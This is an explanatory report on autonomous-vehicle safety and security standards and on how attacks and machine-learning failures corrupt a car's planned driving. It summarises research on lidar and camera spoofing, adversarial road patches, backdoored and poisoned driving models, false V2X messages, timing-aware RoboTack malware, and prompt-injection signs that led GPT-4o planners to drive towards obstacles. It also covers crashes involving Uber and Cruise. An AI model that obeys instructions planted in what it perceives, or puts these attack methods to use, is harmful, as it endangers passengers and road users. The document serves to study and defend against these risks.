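In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the working group, expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change in scope. A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, will let manufacturers set a target for how feasible an attack may remain after they have added protection. In *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025), HORIBA MIRA expected it to be published in early 2026, but in October Breier and Hou still described it as forthcoming.

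### ISO/PAS 8800, for the AI elements

The newest of the four documents is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction and extends ISO 21448 for those with functional insufficiencies. It also provides a model for tracing an insufficiency to its source, and guidance on training data and on retraining, testing and redeploying an AI model already in use.

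ISO says AI changes too quickly and is used in too many ways for detailed requirements to be practical. Developers instead write an assurance argument, which is an evidence-based case that the AI element is safe enough in their vehicle. The hazard rating still comes from the other standards.

The number of standards that apply depends on what the AI does. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) examines a model that estimates a battery's charge and finds ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient, because the model uses no complex sensors. An automated driving system also needs ISO 21448.

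*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into an error rate for the AI component. It argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems. The conversion is difficult because errors differ greatly in their effects. Missing a cone in one camera image usually does no harm, but missing it in fifty consecutive images may put the car in a closed lane. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026.

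### Four causes side by side

The table compares the stuck sensor with three other causes of dangerous driving: a bug in hand-written planning code, an ML component that fails without an attack, and an attack on an ML component.

| | Hardware fault | Software bug | ML failure | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification to violate | Yes, such as the sensor's stated accuracy | Usually, a written requirement | Often only a general one, such as "do not hit people" | A security requirement, if someone wrote one |
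| Repeatability | A broken part usually stays broken, but some faults come and go | High for the same inputs and timing | Often high for identical input, but a slight change in the scene can remove the failure | As often as the attacker can recreate the conditions |
| Meaningful failure rate | Yes | Rarely | Only for a stated mix of driving conditions | No |
| Independence between vehicles | Mostly | No, they share the code | No, they share the model | No, and the attacker can choose many targets |
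| Visibility to diagnostics | Usually good | Mixed | Poor | Poor, and the attacker may work to avoid detection |
| Remedy | Replace the part | Correct the code and update the fleet | Add data and retrain, or restrict the ODD | Repair the weakness, undo the attacker's changes and expect another attempt |

Developers use ML for tasks they cannot fully specify. An engineer can write down how accurate a pressure sensor must be, but nobody can completely describe how road workers look in a camera image, so developers train a network on examples instead. If the network misses a worker in unusual clothing, the vehicle has clearly failed, even though the network may not have violated any written specification.

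This also weakens diagnostics. A stuck sensor produces a reading that conflicts with other measurements, whereas a trajectory into a closed lane can be smooth, physically possible and delivered on time. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a separate monitor that checks an AI component's behaviour against formal rules and triggers a safe state when the component breaks one. Such a monitor would count as diagnostic coverage under ISO 26262, like the check on the pressure sensor. The approach is sensible for rules that engineers can write down, but a monitor that relies on perceived objects, like the collision check of Le Large and colleagues, misses whatever perception misses.

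Failure rates need more care, because developers do publish error rates for ML components. Such a rate depends on what the car encounters:

$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i\,p_i$$

Here $r_i$ is how often the car meets a scene of type $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that it handles the scene dangerously. Suppose a planner dangerously mishandles one in a hundred unfamiliar lane closures. If the car meets such a closure once every 1,000 hours, these closures contribute 10⁻⁵ dangerous plans per hour. In a city that is resurfacing its streets, where the car meets one every 10 hours, the same software produces 10⁻³ per hour, a hundred times as many. The rate is meaningful as long as the developer states the conditions and they stay the same.

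### One weakness in every car

When a pressure sensor breaks in one robotaxi, the sensors in the others are normally no more likely to fail. But the operator installs the same learned planner in the whole fleet, so every car has the same weakness, which safety engineers call a common cause.

Fleets with the same average failure rate can differ in their risk of many cars failing at once. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on a given day, averages one failure a day. If the cars fail independently, the chance of ten or more failures on one day is about one in nine million. At the other extreme, the cars share one weakness, and the condition that triggers it reaches all of them on one day in a thousand. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 cars fail on the same day. Real fleets lie between these extremes. For example, a new type of roadworks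 sign may appear on fifty streets in the same week, and only the cars on those streets will encounter it.

Sharing also makes attacks easier. Breier and Hou point out that if something is identical in all units of a product, an attacker can buy one unit from the parts market and study it in a laboratory for as long as they like. With a shared driving model, an attacker could look for a weakness in one car and use it against the others.

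An advantage of a shared model is that one update can repair every car. Until the update arrives, an operator can take the whole fleet off similar streets after a single crash. With worn sensors, the operator would have to inspect each car.

### Why redundancy protects less against an attacker

Redundancy is the usual protection against hardware faults. ISO 26262 lets engineers build an ASIL B system from two redundant parts that each meet the lower ASIL A requirements, if the parts are sufficiently independent. Headlights are an example, since a car has at least two.

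The benefit depends on that independence. Suppose each of two sensors has a probability $p$ of failing on a journey, and a share $\beta$ of those failures comes from a cause that disables both. The probability of losing both is then approximately

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2 + \beta p$$

With $p$ = 1 in 10,000 and no common cause, the car loses both sensors on one journey in 100 million. If 1% of failures have a common cause, it loses both on about one journey in a million, a hundred times as often. If all failures have a common cause, the second sensor adds no protection.

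An attacker has a strong incentive to look for a common cause of failure. Two networks trained on similar images may both misread the same altered sign, and an attacker who knows that the car has two networks can keep adjusting the sign until both do. The car's software then treats their agreement as confirmation that the reading is correct. A low failure probability measured in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the car can withstand this attack, because ordinary traffic doesn't include such signs.

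Hardware built to the highest automotive safety level, ASIL D, has the same problem. Some vehicle chips use lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results. This works well against a random fault in one core, but a disturbance that hits both cores at once can produce the same error in both, which the circuit can't detect. Breier and Hou cite experiments in which researchers successfully attacked lockstep chips certified to ASIL D by deliberately disturbing their operation.

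Redundancy is still useful if the parts work on different principles. An image that fools a camera will not normally fool a lidar, so an attack that must deceive both is less feasible. However, engineers cannot calculate its probability by multiplying the two sensors' failure rates.

### Differences of kind and differences of degree

The table's column for software bugs gives reason to doubt that AI failures are a wholly new type of problem. A bug in hand-written planning code also has no natural failure rate, affects every car with that code and may pass ordinary diagnostics. ISO accepts that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it gives them a separate standard because they need different countermeasures.

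Most differences between a conventional bug and an ML failure are differences of degree. Hand-written software can also fail because its specification is incomplete, although the gap is much larger for a network that recognises people. Engineers can often find and correct the faulty line in conventional code. Retraining a network changes many of its internal values at once and may worsen its behaviour in scenes it used to handle well, but ordinary software updates sometimes break working functions too. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* supports this view because its statistical methods for showing that a system is safe largely apply whether or not a component uses ML. Its main reservation is that ML needs extra care over problems such as overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

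Faults in different vehicles can also be more or less independent of each other. For example, if a factory makes a bad batch of pressure sensors, many cars may lose braking power in the same month.

Software bugs and ML failures differ in kind from random hardware failures because they come from mistakes in design rather than physical wear. Parts wear out over time, and engineers can test many of them to get a failure rate to use in calculations. A weakness in code or a trained model is present from the first day, and when it causes a failure depends on the situations the car encounters.

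Attacks differ in kind from accidental failures because a person chooses the conditions. In the formula for failure rates, $r_i$ is how often a scene occurs in traffic. If a planner fails only in a scene that arises by chance once in a billion hours, engineers may reasonably ignore the failure. But an attacker who can build that scene at the roadside decides how often it occurs. Attackers also choose the conditions when they target conventional software, as in the remote takeover of a car that researchers presented in 2015.

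Neither of these differences in kind separates AI from conventional technology. When classifying incidents, whether there was an attacker matters more than whether the faulty component was learned from data.

### Events under two standards, or under none

The four documents divide failures by cause, but an event can have more than one cause. A hardware fault may change a stored number in the memory that holds a learned planner, causing it to choose bad trajectories. ISO 26262 classifies this as a random hardware failure, and ISO also includes random hardware errors of AI elements in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800.

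The altered roadworks sign involves ISO 21448 because the network's sensitivity to small changes in a sign is a functional insufficiency, which dirt or snow could also trigger. It also involves ISO/SAE 21434 because the alteration is a deliberate attack. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore propose assessing safety and security jointly. They assessed five limitations of neural networks this way, including poor performance on unfamiliar scenes and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and found that the same limitation often produced both a hazard and a threat. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, had a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker could deliberately cause them.

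Poisoned training data is harder to assign to a standard. The corrupted model ends up in the car, but the attacker may have tampered with the images in a data centre. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to electronic systems in vehicles, including their components and interfaces. Krzeszewski reports that its second edition will exclude external systems and refer to other standards for them. A manufacturer that divides the work strictly by standard could leave the training data to a team that knows little about driving.

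Pranks can be hard to classify as either faults or attacks. If people surround a robotaxi with traffic cones for fun, nothing in the car is broken, and they may not have exploited any vulnerability. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, including misuse by other road users, but the ISO working draft excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Whether the standard covers the prank depends on whether the manufacturer regards it as foreseeable misuse or as abuse.

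The four documents leave a clearer gap for prototypes, because the scope of each refers to series production vehicles. If a developer tests a hand-built prototype on a public road and its planner steers it into a closed lane, none of the documents, as written, covers the event, whether or not someone altered the sign. The developer can still follow them voluntarily.

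## How an attacker corrupts the planned behaviour

An attacker can send a car into a closed lane without tampering with its planner, because a false object or a false forecast can be enough to produce a bad trajectory. An attacker with deeper access can change the trained model or the onboard software.

These routes lead to two kinds of wrong behaviour. In an unsafe action, the car moves when it should not, for instance by speeding up towards a pedestrian it has failed to detect. In a needless stop, it brakes or stays still although the road is clear. This can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway exit can cause a rear-end collision.

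Fooling an ML component does not always change how the car drives. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes model-level attacks, which make a model produce a wrong output, from system-level attacks, which make the whole vehicle misbehave. Its database search returned 9,748 papers. Filtering these and following up references left 21 that describe an attack on a deep-learning component and report what the vehicle then did.

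### False sensor inputs

An attacker can send false signals to a sensor from the roadside or from another vehicle. The attacker needs suitable equipment and a clear line to the sensor, but no access to the car's software. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe how Cao and colleagues aimed lasers at a lidar and made it register nonexistent objects, causing the car to freeze or brake suddenly. Yan and colleagues shone a laser into a camera, creating a coloured stripe across the image that made the system misread the colour of a traffic light. A car acts unsafely if it reads red as green, and stops needlessly if it reads green as red.

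A brief detection error often has no effect on the car's planned behaviour, because tracking software can keep an object in the scene after the detector has missed it in a few images. An attack may also work only while the car is too far from the object for the error to matter. In *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector were quite different from those for the whole car and often contradicted them.

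Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody needed to worry about attacks on object detection in autonomous vehicles, but two teams demonstrated physical attacks on camera detection the following year. Wang and colleagues later found that many attacks had failed to change the car's behaviour because their designers ignored physical facts such as braking limits and sensor position. Designing the attack around these facts raised its success rate by about 70%.

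### Objects placed on the road

Attackers can also change the scene. Sato and colleagues used printed road patches that looked like dirt to make an automated lane-centring system steer off course. Guo and colleagues disguised a patch as an advertisement on the back of a truck. The car behind either failed to detect the truck or overestimated its distance, so the car's planner lacked the information it needed to brake in time.

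Combining a camera with a lidar makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out, because an object's shape affects both sensors. Cao and colleagues printed a traffic cone in a shape that neither sensor detected, and the car hit it.

Placing an object on the road is easy, but designing one that works is much harder. In most of the 21 papers, the attacker needed full knowledge of the targeted model, and the attacks in only four papers worked without it. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider attacks that need this knowledge less realistic, unless the model leaks or the attacker can build a close copy. Two other methods use ordinary objects or readable signs, which the car can perceive correctly, and need no specially shaped object or hidden pattern.

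### Harmless objects that stop the car

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which a planner receives a correct description of the scene and still stops for no good reason. They call a weakness that causes this a semantic denial-of-service vulnerability. An ordinary denial-of-service attack makes a program crash or stop responding. Here the planner keeps running and makes its decisions on time, but those decisions prevent the car from completing its journey.

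The difficulty is to define a needless stop, since stopping is often right. The team's answer is the planning invariant, a rule that has three parts: a driving situation, a set of conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should keep up while those conditions hold. For a car following its lane, the rule is in simplified form

$$\Big(\bigwedge_{x \in O} \text{harmless}(x)\Big) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{stop}$$

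Here $O$ is the set of objects around the car. Under this rule, the planner must not stop if every object is harmless. A box is harmless if it is entirely outside the lanes the car plans to use. A pedestrian is harmless if they are off the road and show no intention of entering those lanes. The team took these conditions from common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

PlanFuzz searches for violations of such rules. It starts from a recorded moment of simulated driving and adds random objects. If an object breaks the rule's conditions, the tool moves it to the nearest position that satisfies them. It then runs the planner and measures how close the code came to choosing a stop. The tool keeps the most promising arrangements, varies them and tries again. Because the planner receives the true positions of all objects, an error in perception cannot explain a stop.

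PlanFuzz found nine flaws in three planners, all of which used hand-written rules. Two of the planners came from different versions of Baidu's Apollo and one came from Autoware, which are both open-source driving systems.

| What the planner got wrong | Flaws | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Space needed beside roadside objects | 2 | Permanent stop |
| Space needed beside vehicles in other lanes | 1 | Emergency stop |
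| Intentions of other vehicles | 2 | Permanent stop |
| Intentions of pedestrians | 2 | Permanent stop |
| Parked bicycles taken for waiting traffic | 1 | Permanent stop |
| Probable programming bug | 1 | Permanent stop |

The flaws in the first row come from safety buffers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane is 3 metres wide, a car is 2.2 metres wide, and its planner keeps half a metre away from any object. If boxes stand just outside both edges of the lane, the planner calculates that only 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 metres are free, so it treats the empty lane as blocked. The bicycle flaw arose at a junction where vehicles go in order of arrival. The planner counted bicycles parked off the road as traffic that had arrived first, and waited for them to leave.

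In one simulation with the complete Autoware system, the car stood in front of an empty lane for about 30 minutes, and the team confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. For safety, a person rather than the planner drove the real car, which carried a lidar past a box and a rubbish bin in a car park. The team then ran Autoware on the recording, and the planner chose to stop in every frame. The method therefore works with real sensor data. However, the study covers only open-source software, and commercial planners may have different flaws.

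Only the probable bug has a simple fix. The other eight flaws come from caution, and a smaller buffer would cause fewer needless stops but raise the risk of hitting something. Wan and colleagues suggest that the buffer could shrink at low speed, when a car needs less room.

Researchers also disagree on which property such an attack damages. Wan and colleagues describe it as denial of service, a loss of availability, while Shen and colleagues class attacks that leave a car stuck as a loss of integrity. Both can be correct, because the planner loses integrity when its plan arrives on time but is wrong, and the transport service loses availability when the passenger cannot complete the ride. A report on such a case should state whether it describes the planner or the transport service.

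### Signs that give instructions

A planner that contains a language model can be vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in the material the model processes and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put such instructions on signs that a vehicle's camera could see. Embodied AI is AI that controls a physical machine.

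The team's main road test used DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about six camera images and then picks an action such as braking or turning. They gave it scenes in which the car should stop, for example because people were crossing, then added a sign to the images and used an automated search to choose its wording and colours. In this scenario, the attacker can query the model and knows its general instructions, but has no access to its internal values or to the car.

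The search matters because a sign with a suitable command often fails. In one example, DriveLM ignored a sign and stopped for pedestrians, but drove on when the same word appeared in slightly different colours. But across all the team's tests, a sign's wording had more influence than its appearance.

They also tested printed signs on a small robot car, with another robot as an obstacle. The table gives the share of images for which the model chose the action the attacker wanted. The team had not used these driving scenes to design the signs.

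| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.9% |
| Driving scenes | InternVL2.5 | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 87.8% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | GPT-4o | 4.3% | 92.5% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4% | 42.1% |

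In the driving scenes, InternVL2.5 picked the dangerous action a third of the time even without a sign, so it may be less resistant than it first appears. The sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, and the increase is uncertain because both rates have margins of error of about 15 points. The result for GPT-4o is much clearer. Both models date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. The rates also measure changed decisions, not collisions.

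GPT-4o's explanations show where the error arose. In the robot test, its output mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The model had recognised the obstacle and read the sign correctly, so perception had succeeded. Its mistake was to let a stranger's sign determine its decision. A test that checks only object recognition would miss this weakness.

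A car has to obey real signs, so developers cannot solve the problem by making the model ignore all text. A separate collision check, like the one in Le Large and colleagues' planner, could still reject a command to drive into an obstacle that perception has reported, but it would do less against a sign that tells the car to wait.

### False forecasts of movement

An attacker can also mislead the planner by corrupting its predictions of how other road users will move. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which a patch on a vehicle made an autonomous car classify that vehicle as a pedestrian. The car then used its forecasting model for pedestrians instead of the one for vehicles. It moved erratically and became a greater danger to itself and surrounding traffic.

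Using the wrong forecasting model for a vehicle can lead the planner to choose an unsafe trajectory. Suppose a vehicle on a side road is 25 metres from a junction and travelling at 10 metres per second, so it will reach the junction in 2.5 seconds. A model that assumes a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second predicts that it will cover less than 4 metres in that time. A planner that relies on this forecast may enter the junction in front of the vehicle. The example is extreme because a real forecasting model would also use the vehicle's measured speed, but even a smaller error can change which trajectory the planner rates as safe.

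An attacker can achieve something similar without a patch, by driving in a particular way. One flaw that PlanFuzz found in Apollo involved a car following close behind with no intention of changing lanes. The planner treated the car as if it occupied the neighbouring lane and gave up its own lane change. An attacker who kept following could make the victim miss turn after turn. The attacker needs only an ordinary car, and the attack might look like tailgating to a witness.

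### Corrupted training data and weights

Attacks on training require much more access, because the attacker has to reach the training data or the finished model, for example by breaking into a developer's computers or getting help from an employee. With that access, the attacker can build in a backdoor and choose when the car misbehaves.

Three of the 21 papers used this kind of attack, according to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. Liu and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model that steers from camera images. When the trigger appeared on a billboard, the model turned right and the car left the road. In simulation, Piazzesi and colleagues made changes that included altering the weights of a trained driving system, and the car left its lane, missed traffic lights and hit objects.

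The third attack came closest to the planner. Wang and colleagues poisoned a controller that had learned to drive in congested traffic. The trigger was a certain combination of speed and position, which the attacker produced with another car. The victim then accelerated or slowed down at the wrong moment and hit the vehicle in front. Such a trigger is hard to find afterwards because it consists of traffic movements and leaves no altered road sign at the scene.

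### False messages from other vehicles

Some cars can use vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication to exchange radio messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. In standard J3186, SAE International specifies messages that vehicles use to share planned manoeuvres and agree on them. To overtake, for example, a car can request that another change lanes. The manoeuvre begins if all the vehicles involved accept, but a single refusal ends the negotiation.

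Each message carries a digital signature, which proves who sent it and that nobody has altered it. The signature does not prove that the content is true, so an attacker with valid credentials can sign a false message. Under the definition in ISO/IEC 27000, such a message is complete and unaltered but not accurate, and a planner that uses it starts from false information.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe an attacker who negotiates with two cars separately and directs both to the same place at the same time. Each request looks reasonable on its own, but together they create a collision risk. An attacker could also use several identities to invent vehicles, which can lead to unsafe actions, or cause delay by refusing every request so that other cars can never complete a shared manoeuvre.

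The team identified 16 attacks and rated eight as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. They judged how easily someone could repeat each attack, how much damage it could do, and how hard it would be to detect. The overall rating is whichever level most of these three criteria received, so an attack that exposes the sender's certificate can still be high risk if it is easy to repeat and could cause a crash. The ratings come from analysing the standard rather than from driving tests, so they show which attacks the messages make possible but not how often those attacks would succeed.

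A car can check a message against its own map and sensors, for instance to confirm that a lane or a vehicle exists. This protection weakens if the attacker can also deceive the sensors. Zhang and colleagues showed that when cars share lidar data, an attacker in the group could add or remove objects at chosen positions in another car's view of the scene.

### Malware that chooses its moment

An attacker with access to a vehicle's software can feed it false inputs at well-chosen moments. In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) built malware called RoboTack and tested it on version 5.0 of Apollo in a driving simulator. They assumed the attacker had the system's source code and could read and alter the live camera feed. They also assumed encryption protected the commands to the brakes and steering, so the malware could not take over the controls directly.

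RoboTack first uses the camera images to build its own picture of the scene and selects the object nearest to the car. It then chooses a false movement that fits the situation. An object in the car's lane can seem to leave the lane or vanish, and an object beside the lane can seem to move into it. Next, a small neural network forecasts how much safety margin the car would have left after an attack of a given length. The margin is

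$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop with comfortable braking. If an obstacle is 40 metres away and the car needs 30 metres to stop, the margin is 10 metres. RoboTack attacks only if the forecast margin falls below 10 metres. Otherwise it keeps watching.

During the attack, the malware makes small changes to the images so that the object seems to drift. Apollo's tracking software averages out measurement errors, which works when they scatter randomly around the true position. RoboTack's errors all shift the measured position in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and each is small enough to pass as ordinary noise. The planner receives a believable track of an object that is leaving the lane.

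The team compared this with the same false movements started at random times. They counted any margin below 4 metres as an accident, because the simulator stopped a run when objects came closer than that.

| False movement | Accidents, chosen timing | Accidents, random timing |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead vanishes | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Vehicle ahead seems to leave the lane | 17.3% | 2.8% |
| Crossing pedestrian vanishes | 82.6% | 10.4% |
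| Crossing pedestrian seems to leave the lane | 84.1% | 3.5% |

Altogether, RoboTack caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs, compared with 29 of 568 with random timing. Pedestrians were easier targets because Apollo's lidar detected them later than it detected vehicles, so at longer range it did not confirm the camera's detections. The malware typically had to alter 14 consecutive images (just under a second of video) to hide a pedestrian and 48 (a little over three seconds) to hide a vehicle.

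The same malware could cause needless stops. When it made a parked vehicle or a standing pedestrian seem to enter the lane, the car braked hard in 246 of 283 runs although nothing was in its way. Across all types of attack, emergency braking occurred in 640 of 851 runs.

Jha and colleagues state that RoboTack caused 33 times as much emergency braking as random attacks, but those random attacks were 131 runs in a different traffic scenario, with the object, the false movement and the time all chosen at random. In matching scenarios, emergency braking occurred in 75% of runs with chosen timing and 27% with random timing, which is less than three times as much. The effect on accidents was larger, at about ten times. The test may exaggerate the danger because the simulated car had no radar and an "accident" did not require contact.

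The access this attack needs is difficult but possible to get. The team cites a 2018 demonstration in which the security company Argus intercepted and replaced the images from a car camera, because the connection had neither encryption nor signatures. An attacker would still have to install hardware or software in the car, and a commercial system's source code is harder to get than Apollo's.

### A robotaxi held in place

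People can also stop an autonomous car on purpose without corrupting its plan. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco crossed the street in front of a Waymo robotaxi, turned back and began screaming at its three passengers. As Erin Griffith reported in The New York Times, he punched the windows, tried to lift the car and threatened to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. The car stayed where it was because it is designed not to move when a person is close.

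The passengers called the police and Waymo. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone stood nearby, and its software does not let riders drive. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man, he moved away, and the car left. A police report supported the passenger's account. Waymo called the event unfortunate and rare.

The man intended harm, but the planner behaved as its designers intended. Driving into him would have been far worse than standing still, so the plan was not corrupted and the ADS kept its integrity. The planning invariant distinguishes this case from those in PlanFuzz. A car violates the invariant if it stops for a harmless object, such as a box beside the lane. The rule does not apply to a man directly in front of the car, so the car may stop for him.

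It is less clear whether the man exploited a vulnerability. He used the car's predictable stopping against the passengers, as attackers do, and a human taxi driver would probably have driven away. But stopping for people is an essential safety feature, and a car that drove off whenever someone behaved aggressively might injure a confused pedestrian. The weakness lies more in the service around the planner, which gave threatened passengers no way to escape. Calling the event an assault that took advantage of an AI system is more accurate than calling it an attack on the planner.

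Griffith describes a different case from 2024, in which a man tried to cover the sensors of a stopped self-driving car with passengers inside and effectively disabled it. He made the ADS unavailable by interfering with its inputs. A passenger might not have noticed the difference between the two cases, since both cars stood still, but only the second man attacked the technology.

### From experiments to real attacks

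Published attacks have rarely targeted the planner directly. Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that more than 86% of the work targeted perception and none studied prediction or planning. A later collection by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, which runs to January 2024, contains 21 attacks: 13 on perception, seven on end-to-end models, and one on prediction or planning.

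The number of papers attacking each part of a vehicle measures where researchers have looked, so it doesn't strongly support the conclusion by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues that object detection is the most vulnerable part. Researchers already had many methods for fooling image-recognition networks and, as the same authors note, could reuse them on cars. The paper selection also included only attacks on deep learning, which rules out work like PlanFuzz on hand-written planners. Results like those of Burbano and colleagues suggest that direct attacks on planning will get easier to find as developers let learned models make more of the decision.

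The evidence also comes mostly from simulation. RoboTack ran only in a simulator, PlanFuzz added recordings from a human-driven car, and the road tests of CHAI used still images and a small robot. None of these research experiments documents a malicious corruption of the planner in a commercial vehicle, and neither do the two literature reviews, which count published research rather than crimes. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an operator would normally be the first to see one and might not recognise or publish it.

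Griffith reports much cruder deliberate interference on public streets. People stood in front of cars, surrounded them or covered their sensors, and each time the car did not move. This fits the experimental evidence that a needless stop is easier to cause than an unsafe action. An attacker who wants an unsafe action has to overcome tracking, other sensors and any collision check at the right moment, but can rely on the planner's existing bias towards caution to cause a needless stop.

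As with the altered roadworks sign, repeating an attack can be much easier than devising it. Wan and colleagues needed the planner's source code and a purpose-built search tool to find the nine flaws, but an attacker can exploit most of them with only ordinary objects or a vehicle.

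## How a machine-learning component corrupts the plan without an attacker

Many of the errors that attackers provoke also happen by chance. A detector can miss a pedestrian even when nobody has tried to hide them, and a motion forecast can be wrong even when every other driver is behaving normally. The output of a machine-learning component usually passes through rules written by engineers, which set things like how long to remember an object or when to brake hard. Those rules often determine whether an error becomes a crash.

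### Missed and invented objects

A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and developers set the threshold above which the perception system reports an object. Suppose a pedestrian in heavy rain scores 0.40 and a cloud of steam scores 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports neither, and the planner treats the pedestrian's position as free space. With a threshold of 0.3, it reports both, and the car brakes for steam. No threshold would include the pedestrian and exclude the steam, so developers have to trade missed objects against false detections.

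Tracking software reduces both errors because it adds an object only after several detections and keeps it for a time after the detector loses it. Engineers choose how long to keep a lost object, and this choice matters most when a car is about to move off. In May 2025 the robotaxi company Zoox reported such a weakness to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025). A Zoox car that was stopped or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second could lose track of a person lying beside it and drive on.

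A Waymo robotaxi made a similar mistake on 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A police officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer, and it rolled forward into a collision even though the officer's signal still applied.

The best-known case of a driverless car losing track of a person is the Cruise collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. The engineering firm Exponent examined the car's data for an inquiry by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Cruise published the inquiry's report in January 2024.

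Exponent found that the ADS had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and was no longer tracking the woman correctly. Because of this perception error, the car followed an engineered rule to leave the traffic lane after certain collisions. That rule is sensible after a scrape along the side, because a stationary car can cause a second crash. Had the ADS perceived the impact correctly, the same rule would have kept the car where it was. A stricter rule that kept the car in place whenever it may have touched a person would have made the classification error harmless. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they responded after a collision.

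### Classifications that keep changing

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but that the software kept changing its classification of her.

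| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
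| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes mattered because of how the software worked out movement. A tracker estimates an object's velocity from its change in position:

$$v \approx \frac{x(t) - x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Here $x(t)$ is the current position and $x(t-\Delta)$ is the position a moment earlier. Uber's software discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. With only one position, it could not calculate a velocity, so it usually treated the object as stationary, even though Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane.

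The unstable classification was the ML error, but engineers had chosen the rule that discarded her past positions. A tracker that kept them could have forecast her path without deciding whether she was a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was still about 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before the impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed roughly 28 metres to stop.

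Other design choices made the outcome worse. The software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The car travelled about 19 metres during that second. After the delay, the software was designed to brake fully only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to keep the two systems from interfering with each other.

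The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate management of safety risks among the contributing factors. An account that mentioned only a "misclassified pedestrian" would omit most of the NTSB's findings.

### Wrong forecasts of other people's movements

Perception can describe the scene correctly and prediction can still be wrong. Many planners receive several possible futures for each road user, each with a probability, and compare the expected cost of their own options:

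$$E[C] = \sum_k p_k\,C_k$$

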